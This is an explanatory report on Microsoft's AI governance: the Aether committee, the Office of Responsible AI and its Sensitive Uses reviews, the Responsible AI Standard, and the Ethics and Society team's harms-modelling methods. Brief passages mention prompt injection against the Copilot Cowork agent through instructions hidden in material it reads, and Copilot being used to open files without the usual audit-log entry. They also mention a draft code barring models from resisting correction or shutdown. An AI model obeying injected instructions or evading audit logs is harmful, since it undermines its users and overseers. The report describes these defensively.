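# Microsoft's Aether committee and the 2023 cut of its Ethics and Society team

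## The Aether committee and its working groups

The Aether committee is Microsoft's internal advisory committee on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Its name stands for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research. Microsoft split its work on AI ethics among several bodies, and Aether advised the company's leaders on hard cases and new technology. The Office of Responsible AI, formed in 2019, writes the internal rules for AI and runs the reviews. The Ethics and Society team, a group of designers, researchers and engineers, helped product teams think through the harms their designs might cause, until Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023.

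Six AI principles guide this work: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft wrote a first draft in 2016 and formally adopted the six in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The principles are broad, and Eric Horvitz broke them into goals in his lecture slides, *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance* (2022). Under fairness, he listed the quality of service people get from a system, how it allocates resources and opportunities, and whether it stereotypes, demeans or erases anyone. Transparency meant that people can understand a system and know when they are dealing with AI. Accountability included impact assessments and human control, while reliability and safety included plans for failure and monitoring after release. He cited the company's security policy for privacy and security,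 and its accessibility requirements for inclusiveness.

An engineer could agree with every item on that list and still not know whether Microsoft should supply facial recognition to a prison. Aether's early work dealt largely with such questions.

### Founding, members and powers

Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, founded the committee with Brad Smith, the company's president, and has chaired it. Sources differ on the date. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's own website, and *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short Microsoft document from 2020, both give 2016, but a later Microsoft web page dates the launch to 2017. Horvitz himself calls 2017 the committee's first year, so he and Smith most likely agreed on it in 2016 and it started work the year after. The date has some bearing on who wrote the principles, because a committee that began work in 2017 would have inherited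 the 2016 draft and refined it. That fits Microsoft's statement that Aether helped craft the 2018 version.

In 2018, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a London audience that the company had formed its own ethics committee, according to ITPro's news report *Satya Nadella*. In the same speech, he conceded that the human writing from which language models learn is "full of biases" and referred lightly to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that trolls had taught to repeat racial slurs. Horvitz reproduces a fuller description by Nadella, in which the committee brings together senior leaders from across the company to draw up internal policies before they were needed and work out how to respond to particular issues.

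Aether's members came from research, engineering, ethics, law and policy. Natasha Crampton, who now leads the Office of Responsible AI, was its chief counsel. Working groups, each with expert co-chairs, did much of the work. According to Horvitz, when an AI use might do serious harm, the working group on sensitive uses studied the case first. It took new or hard cases to the main committee, which discussed and refined the group's view. If questions remained, Aether gave Microsoft's senior leadership a summary of the case, often with several options and their trade-offs.

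In its training material on AI governance, Microsoft calls the Senior Leadership Team the "final decision-maker" on the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters, and gives Aether an advisory role. The one partial exception was the committee running the Sensitive Uses review, which Horvitz writes could potentially hold an application back before release. Microsoft later moved that review to the Office of Responsible AI. Horvitz also says the reviews led the company to turn down some customer engagements and limit others. He gives no count and names no customers, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how often Aether's advice lost Microsoft a sale.

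### The six working groups

The group on sensitive uses has the clearest record. Its task was to work out which applications needed special scrutiny, and in 2017 it proposed three tests: whether the use or misuse of a system could cause serious physical or psychological injury, affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. The same three tests still appear, with new examples, in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

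The individual contributions of the other five groups are less clear. In the 2020 document, Microsoft credits Aether's working groups collectively with the tools Data Sheets, Error Terrain Analysis, InterpretML and Fairlearn. Amershi, Kamar and colleagues, writing about much of the same work from a research perspective, mostly credit Microsoft researchers, many of whom also led or took part in Aether's work. A tool's subject suggests which group it belongs with, but this is weaker evidence than a named credit.

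Fairlearn fits the remit of the group on bias and fairness, which was to find and reduce unfair treatment by AI systems. It is an open-source software package that lets developers check how a model affects different groups, for example by race, gender, age or disability, and then reduce any harm. It covers unfair allocation, such as of loans or jobs, and services that work worse for some groups than for others. Amershi and colleagues write that teams with such a tool still easily overlook fairness, especially when a deadline is close. Microsoft researchers therefore designed a checklist for teams to go through at each stage of a project. This is apparently the checklist that VentureBeat describes as a joint release in March 2020 by Microsoft Research leaders, Aether and nearly 50 engineers from a dozen organisations.

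The group on intelligibility and transparency worked on the problem that people often cannot tell why a model produced a given answer. InterpretML, another open-source package, lets developers either build a "glassbox" model, which is simple enough in structure to read directly, or generate explanations for a "blackbox" model, whose workings are opaque. Data Sheets apply the same idea to datasets by documenting each one's origin, contents and limitations. Researchers later found that practitioners documented data informally and inconsistently, and reworked the format into the Aether Data Documentation Template.

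More interpretable models do not always lead to better decisions. In a round-up of papers by authors who contribute to Aether, Microsoft describes a large study of a hiring task in which people worked with an AI recommender. Those who used an opaque neural network made significantly fewer gender-biased decisions than those who used a simpler model that people regard as more interpretable. The suggested reason is that people rely on their own judgement when they cannot work out how a recommendation was made.

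A fourth group worked on reliability and safety, and Error Terrain Analysis is the tool that fits that work. A model can be accurate on average but fail far more often on some subsets of the data, so error analysis looks for patterns in where the mistakes occur. Updates need similar care because, as Amershi and colleagues point out, a new version can score better overall and still make errors that the old one did not.

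Saleema Amershi co-chaired the group on human-AI interaction and collaboration. The group worked on how people interact with AI systems, including how they know when to trust an answer and how a system sets fair expectations of what it can do. Microsoft lists recommended guidelines for human-AI interaction among the work of Aether and its groups, and these were published as *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*.

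The last group, on engineering practices, looked at how teams build AI. The Aether work closest to that subject is the Aether Security Engineering Guidance, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) attributes to Aether as a whole. The guidance extends threat modelling, an exercise in which a product team lists the ways someone could attack its system, to threats specific to AI. Microsoft already required every product team to do threat modelling, so the guidance was more binding than Fairlearn or InterpretML, which teams can choose whether to use.

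### Media provenance and the Laser studies

Aether also ran special projects outside the working groups. The one with the widest reach began in 2019, when a team took up the problem of AI-generated images, audio and video that pass for real. Horvitz saw these fakes as a danger to trusted journalism and, through it, to democracy. The team judged that AI detection methods would fail to solve the problem.

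They looked for a way to let honest publishers show that their files are genuine, rather than trying to prove that other files are fake. The technology they developed certifies where media came from and how it has changed since, with the aim of "glass-to-glass" authentication, from the camera's lens to the viewer's screen. A visit to the BBC's headquarters led in 2019 to Project Origin, a collaboration between Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*. Microsoft then joined Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic in a larger alliance, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The C2PA released an open technical standard on 26 January 2022.

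Horvitz says the coalition now has more than 100 companies, with over 2,000 organisations in the wider network around it, including camera makers and news producers. Microsoft also uses the standard, and its 2026 report describes pairing C2PA records with watermarks to mark AI-generated content in its products. The approach can help authenticate a file that carries a record but provides little information about one that does not. This is still Aether's most visible influence outside Microsoft. People on the project went well beyond giving advice, developing the core methods and then looking for partners.

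The second kind of special project, which Aether calls a Laser study, stays inside the company. Aether assembles experts from different teams to spend weeks or months studying one emerging and possibly disruptive technology. They look for mitigations that can be introduced quickly and for problems that need longer research, and they share the results with senior leadership. Horvitz names studies of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they work, and GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model. Neither system was public at the time.

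The experts who studied Copilot identified four concerns, according to Horvitz. The tool could create security risks, either by adding exploitable code to programs or by helping someone produce malware at scale. Programmers might rely on it too much. It might also leak information or produce offensive content. The study led to more than 30 requests and to work in several parts of the company. Horvitz lists new safety features and intensive monitoring among the results.

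He uses the word "requests", which fits a committee that had no authority to order changes. He does not say how many the product team met. He gives no findings on GPT-4 and says only that the guidance reached product teams months before general release. Both accounts come from Aether's chair, who had good reason to think well of its work. Still, the committee deserves credit for the timing, because advice on a product is most useful before customers have it.

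### Defence contracts and the Berkeley case study

In 2020, Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of how organisations put AI principles into practice, with Aether as one of its three cases. Her sources included interviews with leaders at each organisation, among them Horvitz. She counted seven working groups in Aether, while Microsoft lists six.

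VentureBeat reported that Newman found Aether had helped write Microsoft's internal policy on contracts with the US Department of Defense and had helped set policy on the use of facial recognition in a federal prison. Both decisions put money and reputation at stake, and they are the best evidence from outside the company that Aether advised on decisions of that importance.

Her criticisms are summarized in Wright's (2020) *Research summary*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In 2019 Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to overhaul the Defense Department's cloud computing, and people asked what an ethics committee was for if the company could take on such work regardless. Microsoft answered that its principles did not rule out military customers, so long as the system was safe, reliable and accountable. Aether never published an objection, but it apparently raised a policy concern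 at an executive retreat that year.

The two accounts are compatible if Aether helped set the terms on which Microsoft would do defence work and executives decided whether to do it. That would match Aether's formal role. It would also explain why the critics saw so little, since a concern that an adviser raises at a private retreat is not visible to outsiders, whether or not anyone acts on it.

Employees in any department could raise a concern with Aether through a line called Ask-AETHER, and the committee wrote reports on these concerns for senior management. Newman praised the line and the direct involvement of top executives, and concluded that ethical leadership has to come from the top. She did not present Aether as a model for every organisation. Wright summarised its real effect as "still to be seen".

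### Aether today

Since the Office of Responsible AI took over the reviews and the rulebook, Aether has concentrated on advice about the newest AI capabilities and the problems they bring. Horvitz says the committee guides senior leadership, the Office of Responsible AI and the company's responsible AI engineers. Microsoft's 2025 report still listed Aether in its responsible AI community, along with Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses.

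A year later, Aether no longer appeared anywhere in the text of the 2026 report, including the endnotes. In the passage on people and processes, Microsoft lists the Responsible AI Council, an executive group under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. It also lists leaders in each division, the "champions" who help colleagues in product groups apply the rules, and a committee of the board of directors. Elsewhere, it describes an Emerging Technologies programme, which the Office of Responsible AI launched in 2025 to examine frontier capabilities and spot risks that formal policy may not yet cover. The programme's first subjects included AI systems that remember past conversations and agents that operate a computer by themselves.

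That is very close to the job Horvitz gives Aether. In 2026 Microsoft published some 70 pages on how it governs AI without mentioning the committee, which helped to write the company's principles. The omission does not show that Microsoft has closed Aether, and Horvitz's undated page describes it in the present tense.

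## The Office of Responsible AI, its reviews and the Responsible AI Standard

In 2019 Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI and gave it several of Aether's jobs. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads it as Chief Responsible AI Officer. Horvitz writes that Aether helped create the office, which took over the Sensitive Uses review and made it more formal. The office also took charge of Microsoft's outside work on AI policy. It worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns the AI principles into requirements.

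The rulebook gives the office an authority that Aether mostly lacked. A product team must report a sensitive use to the office and follow any extra requirements the office sets in its review. The Senior Leadership Team still decides the most sensitive and novel matters, on which the office can only make recommendations, much as Aether did. Microsoft also expects the office to organise staff training, help customers adopt responsible practices and help shape new laws.

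### How a sensitive case moves through the company

Microsoft still uses Aether's three criteria from 2017, on life opportunities, injury and human rights, to decide which projects go to review. According to Horvitz, life opportunities include access to credit, housing, education and healthcare, and the human rights include privacy, freedom of movement and peaceful assembly. In its 2026 report, Microsoft gives examples of such projects, including a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare, a safety alarm in an industrial workplace, and computer vision in public spaces.

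Daniel Kluttz, a sociologist and former lawyer, leads the reviews and discusses them in *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast by Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz. Teams must ask whether "reasonably foreseeable use or misuse" of their system could cause one of the three harms. Horvitz's version is narrower because it requires a significant probability of harm. Under either wording, the same model can be harmless in one product and sensitive in another, so the reviewers look at who will use a system and where.

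Under Aether, hard cases climbed from the working group towards senior leadership. A later process appears in Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training unit for other organisations. It has three stages:

- **Identification.** An employee who spots a possible sensitive use, whether in a sales negotiation or an internal project, reports it through a central tool. The report goes to a local responsible AI champion.
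- **Assessment.** The champion, the Office of Responsible AI and the project team gather the facts, work out the likely effect on people and look for guidance from earlier cases. If they find none, or need more expertise, the case goes to Aether's working group and can climb from there as before.
- **Mitigation.** The office and the champion advise the team on what to change. They may propose technical safeguards, staff training or a narrower project, and have sometimes advised teams to stop.

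Under this arrangement, the office managed the cases and Aether's experts still deliberated on the difficult ones. Kluttz describes a process centred more on his office. His staff decide whether a reported project is in scope, work with the product team, and then write requirements for that specific system. He calls this an "internal consulting and oversight function". The project he remembers best is Bing Chat, Microsoft's first big cross-company effort to deploy GPT-4.

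### The police request for facial recognition

The training unit follows one case through all three stages. A law enforcement agency wanted a facial recognition system to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up prison check-in, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. An employee submitted all three uses for review. The champion and the office went through the risks with the customer, then sent the uses on to Aether's working group.

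The group decided on each separately. It would not support the traffic stops because it judged the technology too immature to prevent serious harm when a match was wrong. Microsoft says that identifying people in uncontrolled settings can lead to wrongful arrests, and that such systems are more likely to misidentify women and members of minorities. After Microsoft raised these concerns with the customer, the agency dropped the idea.

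The group allowed a proof of concept for the two prison uses, on conditions. People had to keep control of the system, the customer had to train its staff, and each side had to give the other feedback. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before going beyond the agreed uses.

Aether's role was advisory, but its working group in effect decided this case. The reasoning is more convincing on traffic stops than on prisons. A prison presumably has better cameras and lighting, and staff have time to check a doubtful match, but a prisoner can hardly refuse a scan. Microsoft does not discuss that, and it does not name the agency, date the case or report how the trial went.

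### Refusals, limits and case numbers

The traffic stops are the clearest documented refusal, since Horvitz does not identify the customer deals that Microsoft turned down.

Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds almost identical to a real person's. AT&T used it for a talking Bugs Bunny in a shop, but an impostor could use it to deceive people. In *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022), Crampton writes that reviews of the service, including a Sensitive Uses review, led the company to restrict who could buy it and define acceptable uses. Microsoft also added technical checks to help ensure that the speaker takes part in creating the voice.

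The 2026 report includes two newer cases. The first is Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and arranges meetings inside a company's Microsoft 365 software. The concerns of the reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The product team made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes content, unless the user has already given permission. Cowork also refuses to assess the performance of individual employees.

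The other case is Copilot Health, which answers medical questions. Its reviewers saw a danger that users might leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it before a limited US release in May 2026. Microsoft does not say in either case which safeguards the reviewers required and which the product team would have added anyway.

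Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Uses submissions since 2019. Almost a quarter of them, more than 450, came between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30%, or roughly 130 cases, were systems built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a separate, broader process in the same year.

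Microsoft gives these workload figures without saying how many projects the reviewers refused, changed or approved unchanged, or how many reached senior leadership. It also calls the same 450 cases "submissions" in one place and "reviews" in another. Kluttz's staff first decide whether a project is in scope, so fewer than 450 may have had a full review.

### The 2022 Standard, from principle to evidence

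Most AI projects do not meet the criteria for a sensitive use, but the Responsible AI Standard applies to them too. Microsoft introduced the first version internally in the autumn of 2019. A group of researchers, engineers and policy experts then spent a year on the second version, a 27-page document that the company published in June 2022 (Fortune, 2022). It divides each principle into goals and each goal into requirements.

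Microsoft wrote some of the rules in response to its own failures. In March 2020, an academic study found that speech-to-text systems across the industry had error rates nearly twice as high for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Crampton concedes that Microsoft's testing had not properly accounted for the variety in how people speak. The company brought in a sociolinguist and set out to collect more data. Under the 2022 fairness rules, a team must identify groups that may get worse service, set targets for the largest acceptable gap between groups, and tell customers about any gap that may exceed those targets.

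One accountability goal shows how far the rules go beyond the principles. It is called "Fit for purpose", and it requires every AI system to be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose a team wants to sell a service that reads emotions from photographs of faces. Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, it would have to produce the following evidence:

1. In the Impact Assessment, a document that every team completes early in development, it explains how the system will solve the customer's problem.
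2. For each model, it records how well the input and output represent the concepts they stand for. Here, it would have to say how well a facial expression indicates sadness, and whether results from the test data would hold for other people.
3. It chooses performance measures and types of error, and sets a release criterion for each.
4. It writes an evaluation plan, carries it out, records the results before release and decides how often to repeat the tests.
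5. It gives customers documentation with evidence that the system suits each intended use.

If the evidence for a use is missing, or later research contradicts it, the team can stop advertising the use and warn existing customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

This is far more demanding than a promise to be accountable, although the team has a good deal of control over the test. It sets its own release criteria, and people from its own organisation's compliance process approve its Impact Assessment. Under the Standard's goal on human oversight, a team that misses its criteria must agree a plan with its reviewers for managing the gap until it can close it, but the requirement does not include delaying the release.

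### The withdrawal of emotion inference

Microsoft was already selling a service like the one in this example. It claimed that Azure Face, a cloud service that developers build into their own software, could infer people's emotions from their faces, along with attributes such as age and gender. On 21 June 2022, the day it published the Standard, Microsoft closed these features to new customers. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

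The company said that experts disagree on what emotions are, and that the link between expression and feeling is not reliable across regions, demographic groups and uses. It also raised privacy concerns and warned that customers could use the features to discriminate against people or unfairly deny them services. The "Fit for purpose" goal requires teams to address doubts about validity like these.

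Crampton presents the withdrawal as part of aligning Azure Face with the Standard. She also writes that cases like this one informed the Standard, so the rule and the product decision probably took shape together. Annette Zimmermann, an analyst at Gartner, told VentureBeat that Microsoft may have acted simply because it could not control how customers used the technology. Her explanation is compatible with Microsoft's own, which lists misuse among its reasons. The withdrawal is still good evidence that the rules had commercial consequences, because Microsoft took away a capability that customers already had.

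Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the withdrawal covered only Azure Face and open-ended access for developers. Microsoft kept the capabilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, and promised only to analyse other emotion-reading systems carefully.

Microsoft kept selling facial recognition, but under a stricter scheme called Limited Access. New customers had to apply, and existing customers had a year to get their uses approved. Kluttz cites the scheme as a case where lessons from individual reviews became a standing programme.

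### The 2026 revision and newer rules

Microsoft added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and over the next two years issued guidance on newer features such as AI agents that operate a computer. It then rebuilt the Standard, according to *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2 September 2026). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the revision.

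The new version has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including systems made for individual customers. The Deployer Chapter, the first of its kind in the Standard, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses.

Microsoft also now separates core requirements from scenario requirements. Core requirements apply at every level, from models and developer platforms to finished applications. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology by finding out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for further checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular situations. For example, when chatbots hold open-ended conversations and remember their users, teams must take steps to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

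The split should make the rules easier to update, because Microsoft can change its requirements for agents without rewriting the rest. Microsoft set out its requirements line by line in 2022, but its 2026 report describes only this structure, which makes it harder to judge from the report how strict the requirements are.

Kluttz's team also runs the office's Emerging Technologies programme, which gives product groups early guidance while formal policy is still being written. Some of that guidance can later become part of the Standard.

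Another part of the company, Microsoft AI, is writing rules for how its own models should behave. Its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft for its in-house MAI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) gives the draft's length as 37 pages. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the division opened a six-week public consultation on 14 September 2026 and plans to use the final code to guide development from 2027. The draft would bar the models from assisting a cyberattack, whatever a user or customer asks, and from resisting correction or shutdown by authorised people. The Standard, by contrast, sets rules for employees who build or deploy AI. Microsoft's applications can also run on other companies' models, which the draft does not cover.

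### Outside checks

The main objection to this system is that Microsoft writes the rules, applies them and decides what to report about the results. The company discloses a fair amount, including the full 2022 Standard and several worked cases, but it chose those cases and its staff wrote the accounts of them.

The nearest thing to an outside audit is certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, among the certified products. An auditor checks whether a company has a sound management process and follows it. This is useful, but an auditor could approve the process without judging whether Microsoft should have sold facial recognition to a prison. The announcement does not name the auditor or give any findings.

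Outsiders also test the technology. Over the year covered by the 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and attack testing. It also worked with eight other firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute help government experts examine its models. This testing can reveal how a system behaves, but it gives outsiders no say over the Sensitive Uses decisions.

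Independent researchers have found faults that Microsoft's own checks missed, as in the 2020 speech study. More recently, outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence of harm to customers, and fixed the fault. Researchers could find both problems because they could study the products. They cannot test a customer deal that Microsoft approves or refuses in private, so outsiders depend largely on employees to raise concerns about it. Over the past year, Microsoft has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI.

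## What the Ethics and Society team did for product teams

Some product teams could not see how guidance from the Office of Responsible AI applied to their own work. The Ethics and Society team explained it to them and wrote rules where the company had none, a former member says in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from team members, some speaking publicly while promoting it and others anonymously after Microsoft closed the team.

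### Origin and make-up

Arathi Sethumadhavan led the team's user research, which studied the people who use a product or are affected by it. In 2020, on The PolicyViz Podcast's *Episode #185*, she said the team had taken its current form around April 2018 and its manager had previously run a similar group. The team belonged to Microsoft's cloud and AI business and had about 30 members. Platformer reports the same figure for 2020 and says this was the team's largest size.

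Mira Lane, a technologist and artist, led the Ethics and Society team, according to EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?*. In Microsoft's undated essay *Responsible innovation*, the team's leader complains that traditional design schools do not teach ethics and that people often fail to see ethics as a design problem. The team therefore put designers, user researchers, engineers and project managers together with psychologists and ethicists. Sethumadhavan had studied computer science and engineering psychology, then worked on medical devices. She expected engineers to think about whom their product might hurt, but interviewing the public was her researchers' job.

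Sharon Lo, a product manager on the team, had moved from a more conventional job at Microsoft. She told Brown Alumni Magazine that she would join people who had already spent months on a product and ask them to brainstorm "all the bad things your technology can do to harm people". Sethumadhavan wanted the work to start when a product was still an idea, but Lo's description suggests that it often started later, when changes were harder to make.

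### From a leader's agreement to a change in the product

An engagement began with what Sethumadhavan called a "formal handshake" with the product team's leaders. Her colleagues worked closely with teams that showed strong interest and commitment. This was a sensible way to use 30 people in a very large company, but it probably meant that the managers who cared least about ethics had the least contact with the Ethics and Society team.

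She recommended first asking what problem the product is supposed to solve and whether solving it requires technology at all. The next step was to list everyone the product might affect, along with the benefits and harms for each.

For the harms, the team developed a method called harms modelling. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* describes a list of stakeholders that goes well beyond customers, to bystanders, children, future generations and even sacred places. Participants then complete four kinds of sentence. For a synthetic voice, the results might look like this:

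- Intended use: if a studio used the voice for new dialogue, an actor could lose paid work.
- Unintended use: if a customer tried to recreate a dead person's voice, that person would have had no say.
- System error: if the voice misread a dose on a medical helpline, a patient could take too much.
- Misuse: a fraudster could use a copied voice to trick an employee into sending money.

The last of these had already happened. Sethumadhavan mentioned a 2019 news story about scammers who used a faked voice to deceive a chief executive in Britain.

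Participants rate each harm for severity, scale, probability and frequency, then give it an overall potential of low, moderate or high. In a sample grid from Microsoft, privacy loss and manipulation are rated high and economic loss low. These ratings are judgements, so Microsoft advises including developers, designers and business decision-makers in the exercise.

The method has four categories of harm: injury, denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of democratic and social structures. The first three closely match the tests for a Sensitive Uses review. The fourth covers damage to society that may be hard to trace to any one victim.

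Microsoft employees can only imagine what other people would object to, so the researchers ran interviews and large public surveys. They recruited people whom product teams tend to forget, such as those with speech or visual impairments, and sought out workers whose jobs a product might threaten. They also consulted experts in law and human rights when they lacked the knowledge themselves.

In some cases they held a community jury, which they adapted from the citizens' jury. The Microsoft essay recommends a session of at least an hour and a half to three hours, with a neutral moderator. The jurors should reflect the diversity of the community the product will serve. Engineers, designers and managers from the product team explain the technology and answer questions, then work with the jurors on solutions to their concerns. In an ordinary focus group, the product team may never have to answer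 a participant's question.

Sethumadhavan thought these meetings persuaded product teams because the teams heard the concerns firsthand. The Ethics and Society team also appealed to product teams' self-interest. Sethumadhavan called ethics a competitive advantage, and Lane talked about changing its image from a "tax" on a product to something that adds value. Depending on the product, the team could then propose a new design, guidance for customers, contract terms or limits on who could buy it.

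### How Judgment Call is played

Telling colleagues that their product may hurt someone can cause conflict, which many people avoid. The team used a card game, Judgment Call, to address this problem. *Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) combines two ideas from design research. Value sensitive design considers, from the start of a project, what matters to the people a technology affects. Design fiction uses invented objects from an imagined future. In this game, those objects are customer reviews of the product.

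UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game* gives the basic steps. Players choose a real or fictional product and list the people who use it directly, those it affects indirectly and those it excludes. Each player draws a stakeholder card, a rating card and a card with one of Microsoft's AI principles, plus an extra card that depends on a wild card from the start of the game. The player then writes a review as that stakeholder, giving the product that rating and keeping the principle in mind. Afterwards the group shares and discusses the reviews.

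IoF2020, a European smart-farming project, adapted the game as *Review Break* and published fuller rules. Three to eight people play for 60 to 90 minutes and write two or three reviews each. One player collects the reviews, shuffles them and deals them out again to be read aloud. In the example, a winery tracks its deliveries by GPS. A haulier had feared that the system could reveal where it operates, but has been assured that its data is secure and has a contract with the winery saying so. A small wine trader says joining costs too much. A hacker gives the system five stars and is pleased with the chances of breaking into it.

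Because players draw the rating at random, an engineer may have to write a scathing review of a product they are proud of. The principle cards help players who don't know where to start. They could also steer a group away from objections that fit none of the company's principles, such as the objection that nobody needs the product. Microsoft warned that the game was no substitute for proper user research.

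It is hard to tell how widely people used Judgment Call. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools has an entry titled *Responsible innovation toolkit* that includes the game but gives no examples of its use. In 2024, Microsoft's own *Responsible innovation* toolkit page still offered Judgment Call, harms modelling and community juries. By 2026 the page offered only harms modelling, which Microsoft describes there as "an informal framework". The team had hoped for more, since its leader described harms modelling as the ethical equivalent of threat modelling, which Microsoft requires of every product team.

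Steph Ballard, the game's first author, is now Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, according to *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (Lyke, 2026). She still describes value sensitive design as the core of her training.

### The synthetic voice service

Custom Neural Voice is the best-documented case of the team changing how Microsoft sold a product. Sethumadhavan said the service needed only 500 to 1,000 recorded utterances to copy a voice, and the copy could say things the speaker had never said.

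The team talked to voice actors because the service might take away some of their work. Those conversations led to guidelines on how open a company must be with the actors whose voices it copies, and Microsoft added the guidelines to its terms and conditions. Customers also had to verify that they had an actor's written informed consent, Brown Alumni Magazine reported.

People with speech impairments had more to gain, since a synthetic voice could give them confidence. Sethumadhavan's researchers studied these users' needs and wrote separate guidelines on designing the service for them.

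Listeners might not realise that they were hearing a machine. Making the voice more robotic was a poor solution because, according to Sethumadhavan, people can find a crude synthetic voice disturbing. Her researchers studied how companies should disclose that a voice is artificial. In some situations they advised against a realistic voice even with disclosure, because people tend to assume that a system with a convincing voice is very capable, and they may trust it too much.

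Microsoft vetted the companies that wanted the service, and one asked to recreate the voices of dead people. Lo's team decided against it, reasoning that the dead had never clearly consented because they could not have known that anyone could one day regenerate their voices. Lo was not entirely comfortable with the responsibility, saying, "Sometimes, I'm like, 'Who am I to answer this question?'"

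The team cannot take all the credit for these limits, because the service also went through a Sensitive Uses review, which Horvitz lists among the responses to the risk of fraud and impersonation. Ethics and Society may have done much of the research and drafting while the formal review made the limits binding, which would be consistent with both accounts. Neither Horvitz nor the team members explain how the work was divided.

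### The 2021 case study

Custom Neural Voice also appears in the main outside description of these methods, the World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021). The Forum worked with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University to examine how Microsoft tried to put ethics into practice. Green and Lim summarise the results in *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*. They start from what they call the "intention-action gap", the distance between wanting to behave ethically and doing it.

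They found that technical tools such as Fairlearn helped to close the gap, as did methods that got employees to think about their work in ethical terms, including Judgment Call and community juries. They also praised a Microsoft product group called Cognition for making responsible AI part of each employee's goals and performance review. They concluded that Microsoft had adopted, or begun to adopt, most of the best practices on a list that the Markkula Center had published in 2018.

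Green and Lim credit this approach for the transparency of Custom Neural Voice and say the product might otherwise have turned out less responsible. That is plausible, but their article includes no comparison with a similar product that Microsoft built without these methods. Microsoft was also a partner in the project, which the Markkula Center announced under the title *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech*. The study's description of the methods is useful, but its favourable conclusion carries less weight than that of an independent audit would.

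In their summary, Green and Lim put three bodies at the centre of Microsoft's system: Aether, the Office of Responsible AI, and a group that helped engineers adopt responsible AI tools. They praise two of the Ethics and Society team's methods but do not mention the team itself, which hints at its standing.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 the team took on Bing Image Creator, a product with much higher commercial stakes, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written prompts. The team set out the risks in a memo, parts of which Platformer later published.

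Testers needed to give only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, to get images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works", according to the memo. The team thought it likely that few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work, and that many did not know how quickly such a system could produce variations on it. The team also objected to OpenAI's new terms, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. It wrote that if the system had effectively replicated someone's work, it was "ethically suspect" to suggest that the user owned the result.

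Much of the memo was about Microsoft's reputation. The team warned that artists would complain, the public would react badly and Microsoft's brand would suffer. It proposed several remedies, and Platformer describes two. Microsoft could block prompts containing living artists' names, and it could also create a marketplace where searching for an artist's name would bring up that artist's work for sale.

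Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted neither remedy and still launched the tool in test countries in October 2022. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo, and that the memo led to further work by its responsible AI team.

Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could have made other changes. The employees' claim is more specific. In the reply Platformer reports, Microsoft does not say what it modified, so it is impossible to judge whether the changes helped artists.

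The legal worry was at least reasonable. In February 2023 Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, and accused it of improperly using more than 12 million pictures for training. The lawsuit did not settle whether Microsoft had done anything wrong.

### What the team could ask for and what it could require

Microsoft accepted far more of the team's advice on Custom Neural Voice than it apparently did on Bing Image Creator, partly because the products differed. Microsoft sold the voice service to businesses, so it could vet each customer and set conditions by contract. Bing Image Creator was for the general public and relied on OpenAI's model, and the team had no control over OpenAI's training data or ownership terms.

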